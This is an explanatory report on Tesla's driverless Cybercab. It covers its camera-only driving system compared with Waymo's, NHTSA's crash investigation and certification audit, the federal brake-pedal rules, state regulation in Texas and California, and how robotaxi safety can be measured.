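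Tesla's guide supports the last point, since it warns that the touchscreen may have no power after a collision. The joystick could then be unavailable when a crew needs to clear a wreck. A steering wheel would help less than the firefighters might hope, because the guide says the car needs low-voltage power to move. A wheel would be most useful for an undamaged car that has stopped in a bad place and can't connect to Tesla.

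### Does remote help mean the cars aren't driverless?

Markey's office argues that cars which frequently need remote help still rely heavily on humans, and that this undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that its agents don't drive the cars. It says the car stays in control while it waits for advice, usually resolves the situation before the agent answers, and can reject the advice.

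Waymo is right that its software is driving even when remote staff give it advice. Aurora, a driverless-truck company that also answered Markey, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. A trucker who calls a dispatcher about a closed road is still the driver. A robotaxi that needed advice on every block would be a poor product, but its software would still be driving.

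The comparison fits less well when the agent tells the car what is on the road. SAE counts watching the road and reacting to it as part of driving, and an agent whose information sends a car past a stopped school bus has done a little of the watching. "Driverless" is still a fair description if this is rare, but if it happened several times on each trip, the software and the agents would be sharing the driving. The frequency therefore matters, and all seven companies withheld it.

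Waymo's reply doesn't cover remote driving. When a Tesla operator in Austin or Palo Alto steers a robotaxi at up to 10 mph, the car has a driver. Tesla says this is rare, but it gave Markey no number to verify that.

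## How the Cybercab drives with cameras alone

Remote staff can help a Cybercab that has already stopped, but they would take too long to respond to a pedestrian stepping into the road. The car has to detect the pedestrian by itself, using only cameras. Condon reported at the launch that Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla holds that cameras and enough training data are sufficient. Waymo disagrees, at least when it comes to driving safely at scale without a human.

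### The cameras and the computer

The Cybercab has eight exterior cameras, according to *Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026). Two are on the windshield, one is on the front bumper, one is at the rear, and each door pillar and front fender has one. The car does have a radar, but it is inside the cabin and mainly helps control the airbags.

Dirt or condensation on a lens can block a camera's view. Tesla tells riders that air may keep flowing when the climate control appears to be off, to help maintain visibility for the car. Teslarati reported that a dirty Cybercab prototype in Chicago had a clean area around its rear camera, which suggests the car can wash the lens.

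The images go to a computer in the car. Tesla's current generation, called AI4 or Hardware 4, performs around 500 trillion operations a second, up from 144 trillion in the previous generation, according to Not a Tesla App, a site that follows Tesla's software. Alvarez describes the Cybercab's computer as similar to Hardware 4, with undisclosed updates. These may include more memory. Basenor's *Cybercab Launching With AI4, Not AI5* mentions reports of more than 32 gigabytes, perhaps as much as 64. The higher figure would match AI4 Plus, an upgrade that Musk described in April 2026, according to Digital Today (2026). Sina Auto's *曝特斯拉Cybercab搭载更强FSD* (2026) also cites an unnamed source who claims that the Cybercab has a more powerful computer than customers' cars. These sources are weak, so the safest conclusion is that the car uses some form of AI4, probably an improved one.

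The car's FSD version is harder to establish. Tesla's rider guide refers to "Tesla's Full Self-Driving technology" without a version number. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla said that the Robotaxi and customer versions had broadly the same architecture, according to the summary in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). The two versions are evidently not interchangeable yet, since Tesla plans to let customers' Model Ys join the Robotaxi fleet through a later version, FSD V15, and is aiming for the second quarter of 2027, according to Mehrotra's *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (2026).

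Musk wrote in November that Tesla's cars will stay on the AI4 computer, which is "enough to solve superhuman driving", according to Faisal (2026), in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*. From 2019, Tesla told buyers that its previous computer was all the hardware they needed for full self-driving, but in April 2026 Musk admitted that the older computer could not run FSD unsupervised (Electrek, 2026). The claim about AI4 is better supported, because the Cybercab already drives without a human on a computer of that kind. It is still unknown whether AI4 is enough for driving everywhere.

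### From images to steering

Until a few years ago, most self-driving software was modular. A perception module turned the sensor data into a list of objects, such as a car 40 metres ahead or a pedestrian at the kerb. A prediction module estimated where each one would go over the next few seconds, and a planning module chose a path that avoided them. Other software then converted the path into steering and braking. If the car braked for no reason, engineers could check each module's output to find the mistake.

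The weakness of this design is that each module passes on only what its designers thought to include. If the perception module reports "pedestrian, 20 metres, standing still" and leaves out that the pedestrian is looking at a phone, the planner can't take the phone into account.

An end-to-end system uses one large neural network, trained as a whole, to turn camera images into driving commands. If drivers in the training recordings slow down for pedestrians distracted by their phones, the network can learn to do the same without anyone writing a rule for it. Tesla moved FSD's city driving to this approach with version 12, in early 2024.

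Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, explained the choice in October 2025 with the example of a large puddle in the lane. The car can drive through it or go around it in the oncoming lane. The better option depends on the puddle, the traffic and how far ahead the road is clear, which is hard to write down as a rule but easy for most drivers to judge. Elluswamy also said that half a minute of video, plus the route and the car's own motion, comes to about two billion units of input, which the network has to reduce to two outputs, steering and acceleration.

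The drawback is that engineers can't easily tell why the network chose a particular path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such hard-to-explain mistakes "black box failures". Tesla says its network can also produce outputs for people to inspect, such as a three-dimensional picture of the space around the car. These should help with debugging, but a correct picture doesn't prove that the network steered for the right reason.

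The Cybercab's computer sends electrical commands to the steering and to a separate brake actuator at each wheel. The brakes have no hydraulic fluid, according to Alvarez.

### Learning from recordings and simulation

Training begins with recordings of human driving. The network receives the images from a short clip and outputs the next driving action. The training program compares that action with what the driver did and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. After a very large number of clips, the network drives much like the people in the recordings.

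Tesla has a lot of driving to choose from. In a post that NHTSA later quoted back to it, the company said that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day, or roughly as many as Waymo had driven in total without a human driver by August 2026. But Tesla's figure must include people driving by hand, and most of the total is uneventful driving. The fleet's size is most useful for finding rare events, such as a mattress falling off a truck, which a smaller fleet might never record.

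Good drivers seldom drift toward the kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. Engineers can replay a recording in a simulator, but the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does. Waymo compares this to "stepping into a video replay". In a closed-loop simulation, other road users react, so the driver behind may brake if the simulated car swerves. The network can make mistakes there without hurting anyone, and engineers can train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for better outcomes.

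Tesla and Waymo both train their driving systems in closed-loop simulation. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's simulator is a neural network that generates the video the car's cameras would have recorded after each action.

### What lidar, radar and maps add

A camera records brightness and colour but not distance, so the software has to infer distance from perspective, the apparent size of objects and how they shift as the car moves.

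Lidar measures distance directly by sending out a pulse of laser light and timing the echo. The distance is half that time multiplied by the speed of light. An echo from a pedestrian 30 metres away takes about 200 billionths of a second. Many such pulses give a detailed three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Radar does something similar with radio waves, and it also uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching. Radar's outline is coarser than lidar's, and neither sensor can detect whether a traffic light is red.

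Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar. *Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo driver* (2026) describes them as working as "a unified system". Waymo also gives the car a high-definition map, which it treats as a "prior", an expectation that the sensors can correct. The map might show a crosswalk around a bend before any sensor can detect it. The computer can then focus on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

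Waymo's software has changed too, and like Tesla's, it now relies largely on learned models instead of hand-written rules. Waymo says that separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights became "modular spaghetti", and that it now prefers a few large learned models. It uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that run efficiently in the car. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. It is too slow to steer, so the faster software uses its output only as a hint.

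Waymo has even researched driving end to end from camera images. It presented such a model, EMMA, in October 2024 but had not put it in its taxis as of early 2026, according to the online compilation *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*.

The main difference in software is that Waymo adds an independent system that tests a proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. This system can block the path.

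### A pedestrian in low sun, then in fog

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing an east-west street in the late afternoon, and a robotaxi is driving west, straight into the sun.

| Source of information | Low sun behind the pedestrian | Thick fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | May lose the pedestrian in the glare | Loses contrast as distance grows |
| Lidar | Still measures shape and distance, with some interference | Loses range, because droplets scatter the laser light |
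| Radar | Works normally | Works almost normally, but gives only a rough outline |
| Detailed map | Shows the crosswalk but not the pedestrian | Shows the crosswalk but not the pedestrian |

The Cybercab has more than one front camera, which helps if mud covers one of them. It helps less against the sun, which can dazzle every camera facing it at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Lidar and radar help because they fail for different reasons. If glare hides a pedestrian from a Waymo car's cameras, the lidar can still detect something of about a person's size and shape in the road, so the car can brake.

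The same glare may hide a red light, and adding lidar or radar wouldn't reveal the colour. The car would have to get it from a camera at another angle, or slow down because its map shows a traffic light ahead.

Fog is harder, since it weakens both cameras and lidar. If the car is driving at 40 mph (64 km/h), reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it covers 9 metres before braking and another 23 while braking, so it needs to detect a pedestrian at least 32 metres away. If it can only see 25 metres through the fog, it will hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph. Radar could give it an earlier warning, although a person reflects radio waves much more weakly than a car does.

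But a car with only cameras can avoid this crash too. If the software detects that the cameras can see only 25 metres and slows the car to 34 mph, as a careful human driver would, the car can stop in time. Its safety then depends on whether the software can detect how poor the cameras' view is, which is the subject of a federal investigation.

### NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility

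NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 because of four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could lead it to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3.2 million Teslas with FSD: the Models S, X, 3 and Y, and the Cybertruck. NHTSA counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

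When Tesla began phasing out radar in these cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. The alleged defect is that this software fails to detect glare, fog or dust and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the warning came immediately before the crash or not at all. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

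Tesla began work on an improved version in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the problem of glare, according to the NHTSA document that closed the first stage of the investigation. The idea is to give the network the raw light measurements from the camera sensor, before the usual processing turns them into a picture and discards some detail. This could well help the network detect a pedestrian who is only faint in the processed image. It can't recover detail that the sensor never captured, and it would help less in fog, where light from the pedestrian may not reach the camera. In March NHTSA still didn't know which cars had the update.

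On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 requests, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, it asked for:

- the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare
- everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us"
- the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
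- whether 15 public statements were accurate, including Musk's that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and Tesla's that it can drive in a whiteout

The internal document has a suggestive title, but its contents are not public. NHTSA says it appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of driving by vision alone. iFeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) relays an Electrek report that Musk once wrote privately that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that he believed no satisfactory radar existed. If so, Tesla based its decision partly on the radar available in 2021, and better radar exists now.

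Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. Condon described the investigation as still under way on 4 September, and there has been no report since that NHTSA closed it or that Tesla recalled the cars over it.

NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes among the 3.2 million cars may be higher than nine. The agency was also still asking Tesla how many miles the cars had driven on FSD. Without that figure, and some idea of how many of the miles were in fog or glare, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate.

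### How far this applies to the Cybercab

The investigation does not cover the Cybercab. NHTSA treats Tesla's taxis as a separate product. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), for example, concerns a petition about the Robotaxi Model Y and the Cybercab.

There are good reasons not to apply the crash record directly to Tesla's taxis. Some of the cars under investigation are ten years old, and the fatal crash happened in November 2023, before Tesla had widely released the end-to-end network version of FSD to customers. Teslarati also found washers on the side and rear cameras of driverless Model Ys in Austin, while owners of ordinary Model Ys have to clean those cameras by hand. And Tesla can keep its taxis off the road in thick fog, which it can't do with a customer's car.

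The Cybercab faces the same basic difficulty, because it also relies on cameras that the sun can dazzle. The alleged defect would matter more in a Cybercab, because it has no driver. In a customer's car, software that detects poor visibility can warn the driver, who may still be able to brake. The Cybercab's software has to detect the problem and slow down or stop by itself. The nine crashes are therefore a reason to ask Tesla how the Cybercab does this, but they don't show that it does it badly.

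The same caution applies to good safety results from supervised FSD. If a customer drives 1,000 miles without a crash, that result depends on both the software and the human, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the human.

### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla's most familiar argument is that humans drive by sight, so a computer should be able to as well. This is a good argument that cameras can be enough in principle, but it doesn't show that today's software interprets images as well as a person does. People also crash in fog and glare, so it may be worth doing better than human sight. Tesla can reply that its car already has some advantages over a person, since it looks in every direction at once and, as one of its posts puts it, "can never get sleepy".

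Musk made a more technical argument in August 2025, when he wrote that lidar and radar make a car less safe because the software has to decide which sensor to believe when they conflict. Radar can indeed mistake an overpass for an obstacle and make the car brake hard for nothing. But removing the radar also removes its warning when the camera is wrong. Waymo trains its models on the sensors together so that the models can learn when each sensor is reliable. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's work on AI foundations, said the company had found visibility far better with the combination, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

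The other arguments are about scale. Cameras are cheap, although this may not lower the price of a ride. Tesla also has millions of cars on the road that, Musk said on the 2025 earnings call, "with a software update become full self-driving cars" (CapEdge, *TSLA*, 2025). The admission about the older computer has since shown that this isn't true of all of them.

A car that doesn't depend on a detailed map should also be quicker to introduce in a new city. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) offers some evidence, reporting that unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, ten months after Tesla's first taxi rides in Austin. Waymo replies that its map allows it to carry passengers without a human supervisor aboard from the first trip, whereas Tesla began in Austin with safety monitors in its cars. Mapping also hasn't kept Waymo out of new cities, since Condon counted 14 in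 September.

### Waymo's "false summit"

In its August 2026 post, Waymo wrote that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive by itself is a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain until the climber gets there. Waymo didn't name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reasonably took Tesla to be the target.

The argument is that human supervision hides problems. Suppose a supervised car approaches a cyclist, and the driver gets nervous and brakes. The software may have been about to brake too, or it may not have detected the cyclist. Engineers can't tell which from the recording, but they can make an estimate by rerunning the scene in simulation. Waymo says that simulation may hide the same kinds of problems, and that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving. It also says that only a purpose-built system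 can safely reach that point.

As Axios pointed out, this standard suits Waymo, which has a long head start in driverless miles. The argument could still be right, but its weakest part is the claim that a system has to be purpose-built. Tesla's taxi software shares its basic design with a driver-assistance product, and it now drives the public in Austin and Dallas with no one aboard but the passengers. Waymo could correctly answer that Tesla has not yet shown it can do this safely at a large scale, but that objection concerns Tesla's results rather than where its software came from.

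The claim that supervised miles can't replace driverless ones is much stronger. Tesla seems to accept it in practice, since it removed its safety monitors gradually and ran Cybercabs for employees before opening them to the public. According to Alvarez, Elluswamy said at the launch that the Cybercab fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles. Waymo had driven more than 200 million.

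## Is a car without a steering wheel legal in the United States?

A car without a steering wheel can be legal in the United States. Zoox's shuttle has no steering wheel, and in July 2026 NHTSA cleared it to carry paying passengers. The Cybercab's legal status is less certain. Tesla has declared that the car meets every federal safety standard that applies to it, and NHTSA is auditing that declaration while the cars carry the public.

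### Who regulates what

The federal government regulates the design of cars, and states regulate their use on the road. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which every new vehicle sold in the country must meet and which cover brakes, lamps, mirrors, seat belts and much else. States register vehicles, license drivers, write traffic laws and decide whether a company may run taxis without a human driver.

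The Cybercab therefore has to satisfy both federal and state rules. Texas can allow driverless taxis, but it can't exempt a car from a federal brake standard. Even if NHTSA accepts the Cybercab's brakes, California can still refuse to let the car carry passengers.

### Two ways onto the market

Carmakers normally use self-certification. The company checks its own design against the standards, declares that the car complies and starts selling it, with no limit on how many it can build. Condon reported that NHTSA investigates only the certifications it believes might violate federal rules. But the agency reminded Tesla that a company may not legally certify a car if, using reasonable care, it "has reason to know the certificate is false or misleading" (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*).

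A company whose car doesn't meet some of the standards can ask NHTSA for an exemption under Part 555 of the federal regulations. An exemption lasts two or three years, according to the law firm Baker Donelson in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. The company must meet one of four legal grounds, and NHTSA must find that the exemption is in the public interest. For a robotaxi, the usual ground would be that the car is, overall, at least as safe as one that complies. WardsAuto reports that the application must include a detailed safety analysis with test results and show that complying would prevent the company from selling the car.

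The exemption also covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla says its Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, and at that rate it would reach the limit in about a week. Tesla had not applied for an exemption when NHTSA opened the audit.

### The rules written for a driver

The Cybercab has harder legal problems than its missing steering wheel. *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026) lists the driver-related requirements that NHTSA has asked Tesla about, and a steering wheel is not among them. The closest requirement is that turn signals cancel themselves when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA confirmed to Cannon (2026), for *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, that the standards don't require an accelerator pedal either.

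Federal safety standards require a brake pedal, which the Cybercab does not have. FMVSS 135, the brake standard for light vehicles, states that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control".

| Standard | Requirement at issue | Change planned for cars without driving controls |
|---|---|---|
| 135, brakes | Foot control for the main brakes | Proposed in June 2026 |
| 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a rearview camera | NHTSA has announced work on mirrors |
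| 108, lighting | Turn signals that cancel with the steering wheel | NHTSA has announced work on lighting |
| 103 and 104, windshield | Defrosting, wiping and washing | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 102, transmission | Display of the gear position | Proposed in March 2026 |
| 110, tires | Placard with tire information | Proposed by June 2026 |

In 2022, NHTSA finished a rule adapting its crash-protection standards to vehicles without driving controls. Among other changes, the rule clarified the protection required for the inner front seats and excluded vehicles that carry no people from two windshield standards, according to Jones Day's *Regulatory Fast Lane* (2022). Federal law therefore already allows for cars with no steering wheel, but the rule did not remove the brake pedal requirement.

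None of the standards in the table measures how well software drives, so whether a car complies with them doesn't show how well it drives. The brake standard tests whether a car can stop within a set distance once the brakes are on, but not whether the software detects a pedestrian in time to apply them. NHTSA says it is developing separate performance requirements for automated driving, but it had not proposed any by late June, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

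### Tesla's argument

Tesla has not published its legal case. It told NHTSA that the Cybercab complies with all "applicable" standards, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* reports its view that the car therefore needs no exemption. According to DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*, Tesla insists that the rules on manual controls don't bind the car. Together, these positions suggest an argument roughly like this:

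1. A company has to certify a car only to the standards that apply to it.
2. Some requirements, such as the brake pedal, exist so that a human can drive the car.
3. No human drives a Cybercab.
4. A requirement that exists for a human driver does not apply to a car that no human drives.
5. The Cybercab meets all the other requirements.
6. So the Cybercab complies, and Tesla needs no exemption.

Nobody seems to dispute the first premise, and NHTSA largely agrees with the second. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102*, for example, describes the gear display as "designed to aid a person driving the vehicle". Outsiders can't check the fifth premise, because Tesla's test data are not public.

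The third premise is true of ordinary trips but not of every situation. Tesla's remote operators can drive its robotaxis at low speed, and emergency crews can ask to use the Cybercab's touchscreen joystick. Tesla could reply that these are ways to recover a stopped car, and that a tow truck driver doesn't count as the driver of the car on the truck. NHTSA may not accept this, because a person using the joystick is steering the car.

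Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. The fuel-leak standard doesn't apply to a battery-electric car because the standard specifies which fuels it covers. The brake standard, however, covers passenger cars and light trucks and makes no exception for self-driving cars. Tesla needs NHTSA or a court to infer an exception on the ground that a pedal is pointless if nobody can use it.

That safety argument is sensible. A brake pedal might even make a Cybercab more dangerous, since a passenger could step on it by accident. NHTSA calls such requirements barriers to good design and wants to remove them.

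The argument is weaker as a reading of current law. NHTSA says its brake proposal "removes requirements" for hand- or foot-operated controls, which implies that cars like the Cybercab must meet them now. Sidley also warned makers of cars without such controls that the existing brake standard applies until a final rule takes effect. NHTSA does say the proposal would "clarify" parts of the standard, but the clarifications it lists concern definitions, warning lights and tests. Tesla could point out that agencies sometimes amend a rule only to confirm what it already meant, but NHTSA doesn't say that the pedal requirement has never applied to driverless cars.

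### The audit

The document opening NHTSA's audit AQ26002, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), is dated 3 September, the day of the launch, and the agency announced the audit the next day. NHTSA wants to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far it depended on treating some standards as "inapplicable".

The document gives an estimated population of 1,000 vehicles but also says that Tesla started the service with a small number. The estimate presumably includes cars that Tesla had built but not yet put to work. It is probably out of date, since the Texas register alone now lists more vehicles than that.

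On 10 September NHTSA followed up with a special order, which, unlike an ordinary request for information, is a legal demand. It contains 21 requests, and Tesla had to answer them under oath. According to Lambert and Scott, NHTSA asked about:

- the size of the fleet, the cities it serves, and any limits on speed or type of road
- how Tesla decided which standards apply, and which it thinks don't
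- whether a human can drive the car with temporarily attached controls
- whether Tesla took such controls into account when it certified the car

The questions about temporary controls could put Tesla in a difficult position. If Tesla tested and certified the car with a plug-in brake pedal attached, that might satisfy the brake standard on paper. But federal law also prohibits a manufacturer from making required safety equipment inoperative, and NHTSA wants Tesla to explain how it could then remove the pedal. If Tesla certified the car without a pedal, it has to argue that the requirement doesn't apply. There is no public evidence that Tesla used a temporary pedal for certification.

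If Tesla fails to answer fully, it could face a Justice Department lawsuit and penalties of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million. These figures are for withholding answers, not an estimate of what Tesla would pay if the Cybercab turned out to break a standard.

Tesla originally had until 30 September to respond. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla responded, but the public version contains only one sentence, "The entirety of this file is confidential business information" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

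Tesla's secrecy isn't a sign of guilt, since test results and design details can be trade secrets. It is harder to see why its reading of a public regulation should be one. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether Tesla relies on the argument above, on temporary controls or on something they haven't considered.

NHTSA had not announced any violation by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Rivers reported none two weeks later. The audit has therefore not settled whether the Cybercab is legal.

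### What happened when Zoox tried this

Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which asked NHTSA for permission and got it. But Zoox first tried the same route as Tesla, certifying in 2022 that its own shuttle, which has no human controls, complied with the existing rules. NHTSA opened an inquiry. According to Axios, the standoff lasted about two years, until Zoox gave up and said it would seek an exemption.

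NHTSA sped up the application process in 2025 and granted the exemption on 30 July 2026, the first under Part 555 for a passenger-carrying robotaxi without manual controls. It found that the shuttle "would provide an equivalent level of safety" to a vehicle that complies.

The Zoox precedent is bad for Tesla, but it doesn't prove that Tesla is wrong. NHTSA evidently questioned Zoox's certification, but according to Axios, the dispute ended because Zoox changed course, not because a court or the agency formally rejected Zoox's reading of the rules. Tesla is also making its case at a better time, because NHTSA is now rewriting those rules.

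The exemption came with conditions that go well beyond equipment. Baker Donelson lists the main ones:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The shuttles may not operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an adult.
- Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases.
- It must report every month on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and send NHTSA crash data and video within set periods.
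- It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger.

NHTSA can also change, suspend or withdraw the authorization. Sources differ on how many shuttles it covers. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) gives 2,500 over two years, while Axios gives 2,500 a year. The yearly figure is more likely to be right because it matches the general cap on such exemptions, unless NHTSA set a lower limit for Zoox.

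Self-certification comes with no such conditions. Tesla must follow the general rules on defects and crash reports, but it doesn't need NHTSA's permission to, for example, run Cybercabs in the rain. This difference may matter more to the public than the missing pedal, since the conditions on Zoox concern how the vehicle drives.

### Which rules have changed

Reports conflict on whether NHTSA has already removed the brake pedal requirement. J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026) stated in early July that the agency had "recently removed" the mandate. Cannon, writing at the same time, described a proposal that could eliminate it.

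Cannon is right. To change a standard, NHTSA normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and collects public comments. It may then publish a final rule with an effective date, and the old standard applies until then. The NHTSA entry on the brake standard is a notice of proposed rulemaking, which the agency published on 26 June. It set a comment deadline of 27 July and later extended it by 30 days, to about a week before the Cybercab launched.

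The mistake is understandable because NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* lists the changes in the present tense, as if they had already happened. But the same press release says the agency had only "commenced rulemaking".

The proposals on the windshield and the gear display, both published on 16 March, are at the same stage. NHTSA has announced that it is working on changes for mirrors and lighting. In its statement on the audit in September, NHTSA counted eight such rulemakings and said it hoped to finish them "in the coming months". It added that "existing standards remain in force" until then. In November, Rivers still treated the foot control as something Tesla had to explain.

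Some changes in 2026 have more legal force, but they don't solve Tesla's problem. On 3 June NHTSA published 14 final rules that removed obsolete text from the standards (Covington, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear*, 2026). One of them removes old wording from the standard on how far the steering control may move backward in a crash, but it doesn't permit a company to leave out the steering wheel. NHTSA has also announced an interim final rule on Part 555 that allows an exemption, for the first time, to cover vehicles built before the exemption took effect.

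If NHTSA adopts the brake proposal as written, a car designed never to have a human driver will not need a brake pedal, though it will still have to stop within the same distance. Cars that keep manual controls will still need the pedal. The Cybercab appears to be in the first group, unless NHTSA decides that its touchscreen joystick is a manual control.

### Texas and California

Texas lets companies vouch for their own cars. Senate Bill 2807 requires companies that run driverless vehicles commercially to have authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, when Tesla had already been running taxi rides in Austin for eleven months.

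The applicant acknowledges six statements about its vehicles, covering traffic law, safe stopping, a recording device, registration, insurance and compliance with federal law. The company must also certify that it has given the state its plan for emergency crews. If the application is complete, the department must approve it, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). There is no fee, and the authorization doesn't expire.

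The bill also exempted automated vehicles from Texas's requirement that cars in ride-hailing services have four doors. The Cybercab has two, so the requirement would have kept it out of the taxi business in Texas whatever NHTSA decided.

The department can take away an authorization in two ways. In the slower one, it must first determine that a vehicle is not in safe condition and that operating it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then notify the company and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the company doesn't certify a fix, the department can suspend, revoke or restrict the authorization. The company has ten days to ask for a review, and another ten after that to ask for a hearing. If the state doesn't hold the hearing within about 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

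A company must tell the department within 30 days if important information in its application changes. The department can suspend the authorization immediately if the company fails to do so or doesn't supply an updated document on request.

Before a company can start, California requires much more than Texas, which relies mostly on the company's word and intervenes if something goes wrong. In California, a company must go through stages, with separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deploying cars to the public. To carry passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. These requirements are why Tesla's Bay Area taxis still have human supervisors.

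### If the audit goes against Tesla

An adverse finding would not necessarily take the Cybercab off the road permanently. When a car breaks a federal standard, the maker normally has to recall it and fix it at no cost to the owner. Tesla fixes many problems with software updates, but it can't add a brake pedal that way. It could ask NHTSA to exempt it from the recall by ruling that the violation is inconsequential to safety, or it could challenge the finding in court.

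Tesla's most practical solution would probably be the exemption it has avoided so far. Under the new interim rule, the exemption could cover Cybercabs that Tesla has already built, and the 1,107 on the Texas register would fit under the cap. But Tesla would have to slow production drastically and would probably have to accept conditions like those imposed on Zoox.

Fines would be a smaller problem. Federal law treats each car that breaks a standard as a separate violation, with a maximum fine of $27,874. The maximum for 1,000 cars would be about $28 million.

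EconoTimes reports that Tesla plans to deliver the first Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026. A recall before those deliveries would mostly disrupt Tesla's own taxi service, but a later one could also leave private owners unable to use their cars.

Texas could act too, because Tesla has to state that its vehicles have an automated driving system "in compliance with applicable federal law". If NHTSA found a violation, the state could ask Tesla for an updated statement and suspend the authorization if Tesla didn't provide one. Tesla might answer that the driving system complies even if the car lacks a pedal. Texas also has a slower procedure, but it seems less suited to this case because a missing pedal doesn't by itself show that anyone is likely to get hurt.

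Axios suggests that Tesla is betting that either its reading of the rules will survive or Washington will change them before the disagreement matters. The second seems quite plausible. Lars Moravy, a senior Tesla engineer, told investors that the company had "a great relationship" with NHTSA's administrator, and the agency has already proposed dropping the pedal requirement. But a new rule would not automatically make the Cybercabs already on the road compliant, because a car has to meet the standards in force when Tesla builds it.

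## How safe are the rides, and how could anyone know?

Evidence of whether the Cybercab drives safely has to come from crash records and mileage, not from NHTSA's audit of the car. Waymo publishes both in detail. Tesla must report its crashes to NHTSA, but the public has only rough totals for its unsupervised miles (those with no safety driver or monitor aboard).

### What "safer than a human driver" means

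The phrase leaves out what counts as a crash, where the driving happens, which humans are the comparison and how far everyone drove.

Comparing all reported robotaxi crashes with police-reported human crashes makes robotaxis look worse than they are, because companies must report minor scrapes that human drivers usually don't. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. According to Waymo, this covers any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. Statistics on human drivers come mostly from police reports, and NHTSA estimates that about 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police.

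The human crash rate also depends on location. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix streets where it operates, and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi with four per million would be worse than the average human driver in Phoenix but better than the average in San Francisco.

The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, texting or driving very old cars, so a robotaxi could beat it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The average is the right comparison for someone asking whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall. A passenger choosing between a Cybercab and an Uber would want a comparison with Uber drivers, but Waymo says no public data set gives both crashes and miles for taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

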